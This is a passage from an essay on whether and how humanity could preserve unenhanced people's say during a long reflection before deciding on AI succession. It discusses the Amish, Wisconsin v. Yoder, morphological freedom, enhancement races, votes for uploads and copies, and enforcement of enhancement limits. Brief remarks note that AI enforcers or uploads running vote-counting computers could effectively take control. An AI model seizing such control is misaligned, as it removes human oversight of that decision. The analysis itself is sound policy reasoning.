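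The details of the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people's views may still rule something out. Suppose the treatment made half of the enhanced group much better at finding errors in arguments and did nothing for the other half's reasoning, yet both halves moved ten points towards succession. Better reasoning is then unlikely to be what moved them, and a side effect of the treatment is the more likely cause. If only the better reasoners moved, insight is more plausible, but the treatment might also have shifted those same people's sympathies. Comparison with an unenhanced population can therefore sometimes reveal that enhancement has distorted people's views, but it can't establish that they changed their minds through insight.

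### Deliberating apart

Christiano has suggested separating people for another reason. He worries that people can manipulate each other through persuasion, which is also how they learn from each other. If Alice and Bob each fear manipulation, both have a motive to become smarter as fast as possible, even though both would prefer to go slowly. They could instead deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, and reconvene when they are ready. They could still deal with each other in the meantime, but couldn't really learn from each other.

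An unenhanced population would give everyone else useful evidence if, after a period apart, both groups reached the same conclusion about succession. Suppose succession is equally likely to be good or bad, and each group has a 70 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they work independently and agree, their answer has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If they disagree, the odds that succession is good remain even, because the groups are equally reliable. If they had talked throughout, their agreement might show only that one side was more persuasive.

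Christiano worries about what happens when the two sides reconvene. Either may have decided while they were apart to treat the other as an adversary, and he thinks it may then be very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology is near its limits. The two sides might share details of their history, or each might join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins the other trusts. He calls such remedies exotic and expects the process to be messy. One reader feared that small groups whose members trust each other would go on thinking well but be unable to pass on what they learned, because nobody outside would believe them.

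If Alice has enhanced herself and Bob hasn't, reunion is even harder. Alice can check Bob's history, but Bob may struggle to check hers, because it could run to a million volumes and she could forge any of them. Christiano also points out that people can most easily promise each other fair treatment before they know who will end up stronger. Alice and Bob should therefore settle the terms of their reunion, including what happens if they still disagree, before either is enhanced.

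There may not be much time for any of this. Christiano had pictured biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but when questioned he conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that some people would still take years or decades, protected by quickly reached agreements that kept them from losing too much by being slow. A reference population like this would have little time to drift, but it would depend on an agreement that faster minds had made before it finished thinking.

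### The Amish

The Amish are the closest real case to a population that stays unenhanced. They are a Christian group with roots among the sixteenth-century Swiss Anabaptists, and they believe that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their North American population at 421,200, across 33 American states and three Canadian provinces.

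The Amish accept some technologies and reject others. Each local congregation, or district, lives by a set of rules called the Ordnung, which members usually review together twice a year, before communion. They ask what a device would do to family and community life. Many districts keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed, where it won't interrupt family meals. Neighbouring districts can decide differently and see how each other's decisions turn out, so the Amish already practise a version of approving change in small steps.

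The Amish have 3,285 districts of 20 to 40 households each, far more than twenty separate communities. Having so many helps with statistical comparison, but the districts are hardly independent, because they share a religion and send reports to the same few newspapers.

About 85 per cent or more of Amish children now join the church as young adults. Couples have five or more children on average, and the population doubles about every twenty years. Church districts rose from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, while only several dozen outsiders have joined. Retention has varied. In his partial dissent in the *Yoder* case, Justice William O. Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 per cent of its young people, and reports of losses up to 50 per cent elsewhere.

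An unenhanced population with smaller families would do much worse. If couples had two children each and 85 per cent of those children stayed, each generation would be 15 per cent smaller than the last. A million people would shrink to about 197,000 after ten generations and to about 1,500 after forty generations, which is roughly a thousand years. The community would also grow steadily more suspicious of enhancement if its most curious young people left in each generation, and researchers might mistake this change for drift among the enhanced.

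The Amish are a less encouraging model for a reserve. The Supreme Court praised their self-sufficiency, and Congress exempted them from social security taxes because they care for their own members. But they sell to outsiders, use hospitals that outsiders built, and rely on a state they don't run to protect their farms. They choose places for new settlements by considering local government, services and the economy as well as the soil. They would cope better than most people if the society around them failed, but they have never had to manage entirely alone.

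### Is it fair to the children?

A reference population that lasted for centuries would consist mostly of people born into it. Wisconsin fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court sided with the parents, finding that one or two more years of schooling would do little for children preparing for Amish life but could gravely endanger the parents' free exercise of their religion.

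This ruling would give only limited support to parents who wanted to raise unenhanced children. The Court stressed how little the Amish were asking for. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, said it would have been a very different case if they had refused all schooling. Growing up unenhanced in a world of enhanced people might be more like missing school altogether than like leaving at 14.

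The Court also protected the Amish because their reasons were religious. It said that someone who rejected modern society on philosophical and personal grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such claim. A couple who stayed unenhanced to preserve humanity's options would be in Thoreau's position. Douglas objected to this distinction, noting that the Court had recognised conscientious objectors to war whose convictions were not conventionally religious.

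Douglas mainly objected that nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. He wrote that a child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that it was the child's future at stake. White likewise thought the state had an interest in giving children an option besides the life they had known.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar idea famous in 1980 as the child's "right to an open future", which requires adults to hold certain options in trust until a child is old enough to choose among them. Bandman's *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) treats *Yoder* as a test case. If an enhancement works at any age, the right favours waiting, because an unenhanced eighteen-year-old can still take it, while a child enhanced irreversibly in infancy can't go back. But if it works only before birth, parents rule out either an enhanced or an unenhanced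 life for the child whatever they decide.

*Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) grants that modern society offers young adults many more choices than the Amish do, but argues that the choices in Amish life are not a subset of them. An unenhanced life might likewise contain things that enhanced people can't have, so counting the options on each side won't help much. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that Amish parents want their children to live by Amish values of their own accord, so those who do are exercising autonomy in a sense. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, doubts that children have a distinctive right to an open future and thinks that their interests and other rights protect whatever that right was meant to protect.

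Millum's approach seems more useful here, because parents can ask directly whether an unenhanced childhood would harm a particular child. The answer depends partly on how much pressure and exclusion she would face. At a minimum, she should learn about enhanced life before she grows up, have her own say, and get real help to catch up if she leaves. Unfortunately, these safeguards spoil the experiment, because teaching her about enhanced life contaminates the sample and letting her leave makes it self-selected. Organisers who wanted a perfect comparison group would have to keep children ignorant and make them stay. In Kaas's story, officials consider raising children from old embryos in sealed environments to get a true baseline, and drop the plan after it leaks.

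### Reasons to choose this life

The arrangement would be easier to defend if the people in it wanted that life for its own sake. Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's end* that human beings have strong reason to remain human, because the value of experiences is relative to a species. Bronstein (2010) explains in *Book review* that Agar objects mainly to radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the most gifted unenhanced humans and could turn them into another species. Agar objects much less to moderate enhancement that stays within the range of existing human ability.

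Agar thinks people would lose a great deal through radical enhancement. There is no evidence that radically enhanced beings would share human values, relationships or art. Bronstein agrees, and remarks that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet few humans share their pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair. Agar also admires long human relationships, people's responses to adversity, and the stable identities of adults. A woman who expected enhancement to make her outgrow her husband's company within a decade could accept all of this without any mystical belief about what is natural.

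Agar's argument supports a person's choice to stay unenhanced better than it supports giving her authority over other people. If value is relative to a species, beings who have already become another species may have equally strong reason to remain what they are. Agar's admirers would also make a biased jury on AI succession. They would have stayed unenhanced because they thought humanity worth keeping, so they would be expected to vote against replacing it. A fairer jury would include people who had stayed unenhanced for other reasons, such as caution, habit or a dislike of medical procedures.

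Agar also thinks the gap in ability could become so wide that moral reciprocity breaks down and the enhanced treat ordinary humans merely as means. For example, people who expected to live for thousands of years might prefer to test risky treatments on those who had only decades to lose. Bronstein adds that many of the world's poor would have no access to enhancement. They would make up much of any unenhanced population without having chosen to be part of it.

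### The four tests

A well-designed comparison with an unenhanced population would reveal value drift better than a delegate's own memory could, and it might reveal a shift too small to see in any one person. It would require twenty or more separate unenhanced communities with good records and very little contact with enhanced people. It would not detect changes on questions that nobody had thought to ask.

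An unenhanced population used as a yardstick can sometimes show that better reasoning didn't cause a change, but it can't show whether the change is an improvement. A population used as a jury could try to judge that, but its members would have to hear the case for the change and might not be able to follow it. A population held in reserve would keep the old values, mistakes included.

Isolation protects the people who serve as a yardstick or a reserve from being swayed by enhanced people's arguments, but it also keeps them from hearing any good ones. Jurors can't be isolated in this way, because they have to hear the arguments they judge. They could hear evidence in several separate panels, so that one brilliant speech wouldn't sway them all, but an argument that exploited a common human weakness would work on every panel.

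Only the jury has any formal power to stop the enhanced, and that power would last only as long as the enhanced respected it. Similarly, the Amish were able to keep their children out of high school because a court of highly educated outsiders agreed to let them.

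## Does making enhancement voluntary protect people who decline it?

People in a long reflection could choose whether to enhance themselves, as young Amish adults choose whether to join the church. Nobody would need to set up an unenhanced population, because the people who declined would form one. The right to decline would protect a person from unwanted changes to her own brain. But the verdict on AI succession would bind her too, and other people's enhancements could affect that verdict.

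### Morphological freedom

In *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Anders Sandberg, co-author of *The Wisdom of Nature*, makes the best-known case for leaving the choice to individuals. He defends a right to modify oneself as one wishes, which he derives from more familiar rights. A right to life is worth little without the freedom to act on it, and that freedom is worth little if other people control one's body. Control of one's body includes changing it, and since people think with their brains, freedom of thought covers changes to the brain as well. The right is a negative one, so others may not stop a man from turning his skin green, for example, but they don't have to help him or pay for it.

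Sandberg thinks a right that covers both changing oneself and refusing to change would protect people who decline enhancement better than rules that only guard against coercion. He expects support for those rules to fade as the treatments become familiar, whereas people who want to change would have their own reasons to defend the right.

Sandberg imagines an official who hopes to save public money by curing disabled people, some of whom regard their disability as part of who they are. If the law forbade only compulsory cures, the official could still denounce people as irresponsible for refusing. Sandberg therefore wants law and custom to protect people with unusual bodies from discrimination too. Unenhanced people in a mostly enhanced society would need the same protection.

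He also argues that people need the freedom to try different approaches and compare the results, because they have different ideas of happiness and even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it. He adds that individuals may make mistakes as often as governments do, but a government's mistake affects everyone.

Suppose that every enhancement on sale has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that corrupts its users' values. If a government chooses one enhancement for everybody, there is a 10 per cent chance that it corrupts everybody's values. If people instead divide equally among ten enhancements with independent flaws, one person in ten on average still ends up with corrupted values, but the chance that most people do is only about 1 in 6,800.

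People may not divide equally. Sandberg accepts that a large majority might choose popular tools, though he expects a diverse society to value those who don't. If 60 per cent of people choose the same enhancement, even freely, the chance of a corrupted majority returns to 10 per cent.

### Consenting for oneself and for others

A pilot can consent to a drug that makes her fearless, but not on behalf of her passengers. Sandberg's argument about error assumes that a personal choice mostly affects the person who makes it. That is true of turning one's skin green, but not of changing one's motives and then voting on everyone's future.

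Making enhancement voluntary gives people who decline it some protection, but less when the vote is already close. In the earlier example of a hundred-member assembly, the enhancement won over one in five opponents of AI succession. With 60 opponents, 55 would have to volunteer before the motion got the 51 votes it needed. If 48 members already favoured succession, 15 volunteers would be enough, and the 37 opponents who had declined would be outvoted.

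The assembly could let people enhance themselves but bar them from voting on succession afterwards. That would respect their control over their own bodies, but it would be the kind of discrimination that Sandberg wants to prevent. It would also exclude anyone whom enhancement had made wiser, and give people a reason to hide that they had enhanced themselves.

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He lists deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems among the special cases where consent is problematic, and says every ethical system has such borderline cases. Treating them as borderline is reasonable when defending a general right, but changes to motivation are the main concern in a long reflection.

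### Can anyone give informed consent to new values?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Laurie Paul argues that people can't make some choices by the usual rational method. That method is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. An outcome's value depends partly on what living through it would be like. Paul thinks people have to judge this by imagining it, and that they can't imagine a kind of experience they have never had. A person deciding whether to become a vampire therefore can't estimate how good that outcome would be. Becoming a vampire may also change her preferences, in which case she has to decide whether to judge the outcome by her current preferences or by those she would have as a vampire.

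*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) compares the choice of radical enhancement to a game show in which a contestant has to choose between an orange, fluffy box and a purple, shiny one. She knows a lot about the boxes, but nothing that tells her which contains more money. Nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, so a person offered one would be in much the same position. Refusing is easier to justify, because the person already knows what their present life is like.

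Paul's own solution is that people can choose an experience to discover what it is like, whether it turns out good or bad. *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, reports that few philosophers accept this. One problem is that it doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. Curiosity would also be a poor reason for a delegate to alter the values she will use to judge AI succession.

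Other philosophers reject parts of Paul's argument:

- Isaacs replies that standard decision theory only requires people to act on their present preferences, so a transformative choice is an ordinary choice with a lot of uncertainty.
- Bykvist and Stefánsson, and also Chang, argue that people can often decide on other grounds than what an experience would be like. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, points out that it seems perfectly possible to refuse rationally to become a vampire. One can object to drinking people's blood without knowing how it tastes.
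- Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, and also Pettigrew, allow people to rely on the testimony of others. Paul grants that this can sometimes make a choice rational, but thinks it usually costs the choice its authenticity.
- Mathony and Messerli found in a meta-analysis that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

These replies make a good case that people can choose parenthood rationally, but they are less reassuring about radical enhancement. Research on how well people predict their feelings can't include anyone with an IQ of 500. Testimony is also harder to use. *Cognitive enhancement as transformative experience* argues that people closely acquainted with dementia may have relevant things to say about cognitive enhancement, even if it is transformative. But the people who know most about a change of motives are those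 who have had one, and the change may affect what they recommend. Paul warns that vampires who recommend becoming a vampire do so based on the preferences they have as vampires.

Volunteers could still learn from records of earlier recipients. A doctor might tell a delegate that 30 of the last 100 people to take the treatment came to favour AI succession within a year, compared with 5 of 100 who took a placebo. The delegate wouldn't know what it was like to be one of the 30, but she would know that the treatment might change her vote, which is what matters most to people who decline. No one could tell from these figures whether the 30 had learned something.

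Doctors already face a version of this problem. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that the principle of informed consent is inadequate for transformative choices. Smith and Sisti, whose work Villiger discusses, think that patients can consent to psychedelic therapy if the consent process is more demanding than usual. They note that nobody questions consent to psychotherapy, which can also change people. One answer is that psychotherapy usually works slowly, so patients can see how it is changing them and stop.

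Gradual enhancement would have the same advantage, but only up to a point. Carel and Kidd, also in Villiger's survey, describe experiences that transform people only in combination. Someone might give valid consent to each of thirty small changes without consenting to their combined result, much as Quinn's self-torturer accepts each increase in current but hates the level he ends up at.

Lyreskog and McKeown doubt that any of this justifies a ban, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as having children. They suggest that others help people decide, as groups for prospective parents do now. Parenthood is also a fair challenge to anyone who worries about enhanced voters, because it can change what people care about, yet nobody thinks parents should lose the vote. However, people have known parents all their lives, so they have a fair idea of how parenthood changes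 someone. Parents can also explain their new opinions to people without children, who are just as intelligent as they are.

### The race to enhance

People may make a well-informed choice that they would rather not have faced. Christiano's Alice and Bob would both rather go slowly, but may race for fear of manipulation. The table gives illustrative scores for how much each likes the possible outcomes.

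| | Bob waits | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | Alice 4, Bob 4 | Alice 0, Bob 3 |
| **Alice races** | Alice 3, Bob 0 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

Alice and Bob both like mutual restraint best. If Alice is sure that Bob will wait, she will wait too, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If she is sure that he will race, she will race, because 2 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore each stable once both people expect it.

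Suppose Alice thinks Bob will wait with probability *p*. Waiting is worth 4*p* to her on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. She will wait only if *p* is more than two thirds. At 60 per cent she will race, even though she would prefer that they both wait, has no wish to manipulate Bob, and thinks he will probably wait.

Restraint is harder to maintain in a larger group if one person racing is as bad for the others as Bob's racing is for Alice. Suppose that each person is 95 per cent likely to wait, independently of the others. In a group of eight, each member can be 70 per cent confident that the other seven will all wait, which is enough to maintain restraint. In a group of nine, that confidence falls to 66 per cent, which is slightly too low.

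People can also be tempted to race even if they don't fear that others will. If being the only one to race were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could decide the question of AI succession, Alice would do better by racing whatever she expected Bob to do. Both would then race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if neither had raced.

Bob might prevent this by watching her. If he notices in time to catch up, she gets only 2, so racing is worse for her on average than waiting when his chance of noticing in time is more than one third. But a change to someone's brain may be easy to hide, and someone would have to enforce an agreement to wait.

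In a race, Alice could truthfully sign a form stating that nobody had made her enhance herself. Sandberg's right would still protect her from anyone who tried to force her, but not from the disadvantage of being the only person who refused. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman include pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family among the ways changes to the mind could do harm. They are particularly worried about pressure to become extremely loyal to a faction. If one party's members removed their own doubts, their opponents might feel they had to do the same.

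They also warn of what amounts to capture, and suggest raising standards for informed consent and restricting some kinds of change. Such restrictions would conflict with Sandberg's principle that social obligations may never override a person's right to modify herself. In a race, though, a limit on everyone could let Alice and Bob enhance themselves slowly, as both wanted.

### Copies and votes

Suppose that 20 people in a community of 1,000 become uploads and the other 980 decline. Each upload can copy itself, and every copy has a vote. If the number of uploads doubled every month, they would first outnumber the people who declined after six months, by 1,280 votes to 980.

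Getting more people to decline would gain very little time. A single upload could outnumber 999 people after ten doublings. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't help much either. The 20 uploads would need seven doublings to reach two thirds of the vote and eight to reach three quarters.

Uploads might take over without intending to. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that it could be profitable to keep producing digital workers until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. A person with a body to feed might not survive on those wages. Digital workers would then become a large majority of voters as a side effect of hiring, and people who had declined to upload might have to do so after all to make a living.

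*Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether democracy could survive when one person can become many. Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either abandon the rule of one vote per mind or regulate the production of minds. Regulators might issue a limited number of permits to reproduce, or require anyone creating a mind to set aside enough money to support it. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* objects that giving every copy a vote would lead to severe restrictions on legal copying, even though copying could be very useful for other purposes.

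Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making copies share their creator's vote. The 20 people who uploaded would keep 20 votes between them however often they copied themselves, and the 980 others would keep 980. After six doublings, each copy would have one sixty-fourth of a vote.

This seems harsh on the copies, who may have the same thoughts and feelings as any other voter. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They test a rule that treats beings unequally by asking whether people would accept it for humans in a similar position. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves, they would probably change the constitution so that nobody could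 win an election by paying for the most duplicates.

The test supports sharing a vote among copies made last week. It is less convincing for copies who have lived apart for fifty years and now disagree, since each is a separate person who never agreed to share. But if copies gained a full vote after a certain time, people could make copies early and wait. The rule also doesn't cover digital minds that aren't copies of anybody. Denying them all a vote would exclude them, but giving each of them one would bring back the original problem.

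Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to protect human rights and property. They recognise that people may object to designing minds to agree with an arrangement. The objection is very strong for a vote on AI succession, because whoever chose the voters' motives could choose the result.

They separately propose a compromise under which humans keep 0.01 per cent of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do. Advanced AI could make the world so rich that most humans would find this share almost as good as having everything. The compromise could protect people who declined enhancement from poverty, but it wouldn't preserve their say over who shapes the future.

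Giving each original person one vote does preserve it on paper and solves the headcount problem for as long as the rule lasts, but the uploads would still have other advantages. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, which would give the uploads far more time to prepare their case. The 1,280 copies could also assign one canvasser to each of the 980 other voters and have 300 left over. They would have 20 votes of their own, so they would need to persuade 481 other voters to get a majority.

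### The four tests

People who declined enhancement could notice changes in enhanced people's values if they had records from before and after each treatment. Morphological freedom, the right to change oneself, doesn't provide these records because it doesn't require anyone to report their changes. The community could make testing a condition of voting on AI succession, and people who gave up that vote could still enhance themselves in private.

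If people enhance themselves in different ways, those who decline have some help in judging whether a change is an improvement. Groups with different enhancements are less likely to share a flaw, so their agreement about AI succession would deserve more weight, as it would if they had deliberated separately. They can also look for mistakes in each other's arguments that an unenhanced person would miss. A race to enhance would make these checks less useful by pushing everyone towards whichever enhancement gave the greatest advantage.

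A person who declines enhancement can still hear enhanced people's arguments for AI succession, and declining does nothing to help her resist them. If the most capable of those who declined later enhance themselves because they fear manipulation, the remaining group will be easier to persuade.

The right to decline lets each person refuse changes to her own brain, but not prevent changes to anyone else's. To stop enhanced people from handing the future to AI systems, those who declined would need enough votes and a way to enforce the result. A rule of one vote per original person could give them enough votes, but the uploads might be running the computers that counted the votes.

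## Who could enforce limits on enhancement for so long?

Every safeguard described so far relies on someone to enforce it. Somebody has to withhold the twelfth enhancement, switch off the delegates' implants for a month, keep an earlier self's saved copy running and count the votes honestly. It might be simpler to limit how much people may enhance themselves before the verdict on AI succession, so that nobody gets far ahead. The limit would have to apply everywhere, because one group that escaped it could overtake everyone else, and last as long as the reflection did.

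### Hanson's and Stocker's objections

Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that nobody could enforce such limits for so long without remaking the world. Large changes often come from small choices that people make without considering their combined effect. Suppose some parents pay for a slightly better memory for their children because the neighbours have done so. Teachers start to set longer texts, employers start to expect more, and after forty years a person with an ordinary memory can't find work. Any family could have declined the enhancement, but by then reversing the change would be ruinously expensive.

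Hanson thinks that preventing such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than averting a few exceptional disasters such as nuclear war, and that it would deserve the name "world government". He also doubts that the long reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to think it ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

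Stocker had raised a related problem in 2020. The reflection is supposed to begin once humanity is safe, but people may have to make irreversible choices to become safe. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people were meant to consider choices of that size during the reflection. Enhancement raises the same difficulty, because MacAskill has suggested that intellectually augmented people might do the reflecting. Somebody would then have to decide to augment them before the reflection on whether that was wise. Stocker also doubts that five hundred generations would give up their own interests for distant descendants. They might if most of them lived to see the end, but that would require extending human lives enormously, which is another question for the reflection.

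Stocker also expects people to cheat. A group will leave early to settle the galaxy if it gains more by being first than it loses by cutting the reflection short. Everyone else can see this, so they have less reason to wait, and Stocker concludes that people would put the chance of finishing the reflection at zero. That seems too strong, since two rival groups would both wait if each trusted the other enough. But that trust would have to survive every change of government for thousands of years, and Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold people to the plan.

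### Is strong enhancement radical?

Ord answered much of Hanson's objection in a 2026 reply under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, where he said that only radical technologies and choices would wait. If people may go on changing their music, cities and marriage customs, nobody has to police ordinary life. In *The Precipice*, Ord had guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough, and warned that a world government might lock in bad values.

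Strong enhancement seems to belong with Ord's examples, superintelligence and the settlement of the galaxy. When *The Precipice* discusses steps that could lock in much of humanity's future, it mentions genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a great diversity of new biological forms.

But adding enhancement to the list makes the bare minimum much larger. Inspectors looking for superintelligence could start with the companies that own enormous computers, while those looking for enhancement would have to watch clinics, drug makers and perhaps anyone with a brain scanner. Hanson's point about small choices also applies here, because none of thirty-five modest memory treatments would be radical by itself. A rule against radical enhancement would have to limit the total, so somebody would need a record of every enhancement each person had already had.

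### What enforcers would have to do

Enforcers would first have to define the limit. A ban on particular procedures is easy to state, but people can look for others. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that companies already screen embryos for traits such as IQ and height. A ban on editing embryos would not stop this screening. A cap on results, such as a maximum score on a memory test, would cover every method, but it would also catch people born with extraordinary memories and miss anyone who deliberately gave a few wrong answers. A cap on results couldn't cover motives, because there is no agreed scale for measuring them.

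Detecting breaches would be difficult even with a good test. Suppose one person in 10,000 has exceeded the limit, and a brain scan identifies 99 per cent of offenders but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In a city of ten million, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 offenders and 99,990 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be an offender. Inspectors would need a second, more thorough test for the roughly 100,000 suspects. Sandberg would presumably object to the first test, because he derives the right to change one's brain partly from freedom of thought.

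Then the enforcers would have to deal with the offenders. A girl whose parents had her edited as an embryo has done nothing wrong and has no earlier brain to return to. Punishing her parents wouldn't reduce her abilities, and barring her from office would punish her for their choice. Adults who enhanced themselves are easier to blame but may be harder to handle. Others will follow them if they keep their enhancements, but the threat of removal gives them a reason to hide or, once they are capable enough, to fight. An amnesty would bring some of them forward, but other people could then breach the limits and wait for the next one.

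### The enforcers' own temptation

Inspectors who enforce a limit on enhancement could ask to be exempt from it, much as police cars may exceed the speed limit to catch speeding drivers. They might have a good case, since an inspector of ordinary ability might never find an enhancement that a much cleverer person had hidden. But exempt inspectors would be the most enhanced group in the world, with a monopoly on force and a legal duty to keep everyone else behind. Even without an exemption, they would be well placed to enhance themselves secretly, because they would handle the confiscated equipment and know better than anyone how to avoid detection.

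Several countries could share the work and inspect each other's inspectors. That would make the inspectorate harder to corrupt, but each country would have to believe that the others weren't secretly enhancing their own staff. A rumour that they were could start an enhancement race.

AI systems might do the inspecting instead. A program that only compared brain scans would be one of the narrow tools Ord favours, and people would still decide what to do with the results. But AI systems that could restrain every enhanced human for ten thousand years would already have the power that humanity was deciding whether to hand over, so appointing them as enforcers would settle the question of succession.

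Any enforcer would also have to stay faithful to its original purpose. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations seem roughly immortal, yet their values often change a lot. The same could happen to an inspectorate founded to protect the reflection, and after three centuries its staff might work mainly to protect its budget.

### Bostrom on selection, and the lock-in paradox

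Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) explains why letting each country set its own limit could fail, though these dangers might lead people to prefer it. He imagines a future in which minds can copy and redesign themselves and must compete for resources. In one scenario, uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it more efficiently, until the economy is hugely productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds survive but give up jokes, love and games, because those who spend time on such things fall behind those who only work.

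Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One restricts enhancement and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the other sets no limits and grows by 2 per cent. The restrained group's share of the total falls from half to about 27 per cent after a century and to less than 1 per cent after five centuries. It would still be richer than ever, and might be content if the other group left it alone, but it would have very little say over who shapes the future. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only globally coordinated control of human evolution could stop the kinds of beings people care about from being outcompeted.

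His argument is conditional, because competition will not eliminate conscious, playful minds if they turn out to be the most productive. But no one can count on that, and in a reflection lasting millennia, even a small disadvantage would have time to matter.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a world order that could enforce such limits for so long. A singleton, as he calls it, has a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, including threats from inside, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain. During a long reflection, preventing every threat would mean being able to defeat every enhanced group that ever tried to overthrow it.

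MacAskill describes a similar problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants to avoid value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future permanently. If people leave cultures to compete, the one best at conquering the others may impose its values on everybody. To prevent that, people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, a problem MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. He suggests, for example, international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law restrains monopolies. A limit on enhancement would be a similar rule, but it would restrict how capable people could become.

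Hanson thinks this remedy may be worse than the problem, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze the world's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that very stable institutions could be an existential risk if they served badly chosen values, but that humane values and liberal democracy may need some stability to survive.

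*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post about MacAskill's book, criticises him for showing little interest in the institutions that sustain a plurality of values, and argues that people can have such plurality without permanent war. On this view, those who fear rigidity should study how institutions prevent empire. This advice is sensible and favours several inspectorates over one. It doesn't remove the paradox, because the arrangement that kept any inspectorate from dominating the others would itself have to last.

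People could also put an end date on the limit. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A mistaken limit would then expire unless people renewed it. But a sound one could lapse too, and a single lapse might let someone get permanently ahead.

### Heritable genome editing since 2018

Governments already have some experience enforcing a limit of this sort without a world government. Many forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo.

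On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that his team had helped a Chinese couple have twin girls from edited embryos. He said he wanted to protect them against HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, China later added an explicit ban on implanting edited embryos to its criminal code. Foong (2025) notes in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui has since left prison and returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

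After the scandal, several leading scientists used the journal *Nature* to call for an international agreement not to approve such pregnancies unless certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that others in the field disagreed. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies went further and called for a ten-year global halt, because they considered the procedure too risky and ethically fraught (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their appeal has no legal force and can only guide national legislatures, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

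National laws are therefore the main restraint. About 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* (2026). Japan had relied on guidelines without penalties, and JST, the country's science and technology agency, reported that an expert panel thought legal regulation was needed to make them effective. Parliament passed a ban in July 2026, which takes effect in July 2027. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026).

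At least two American companies, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, have started to work towards gene-edited babies. American law forbids using edited embryos to produce a baby, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would do so. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, told NPR that she hopes to gather enough safety data to change Congress's mind. She wants to prevent inherited diseases, and TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* (2026) reports that she rules out enhancing traits such as intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that the industry is being honest and thinks its real business is improving babies. In November 2025, ISCT, one of the three organisations behind the moratorium, responded to such commercial efforts in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on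 Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) by calling for enforceable global governance.

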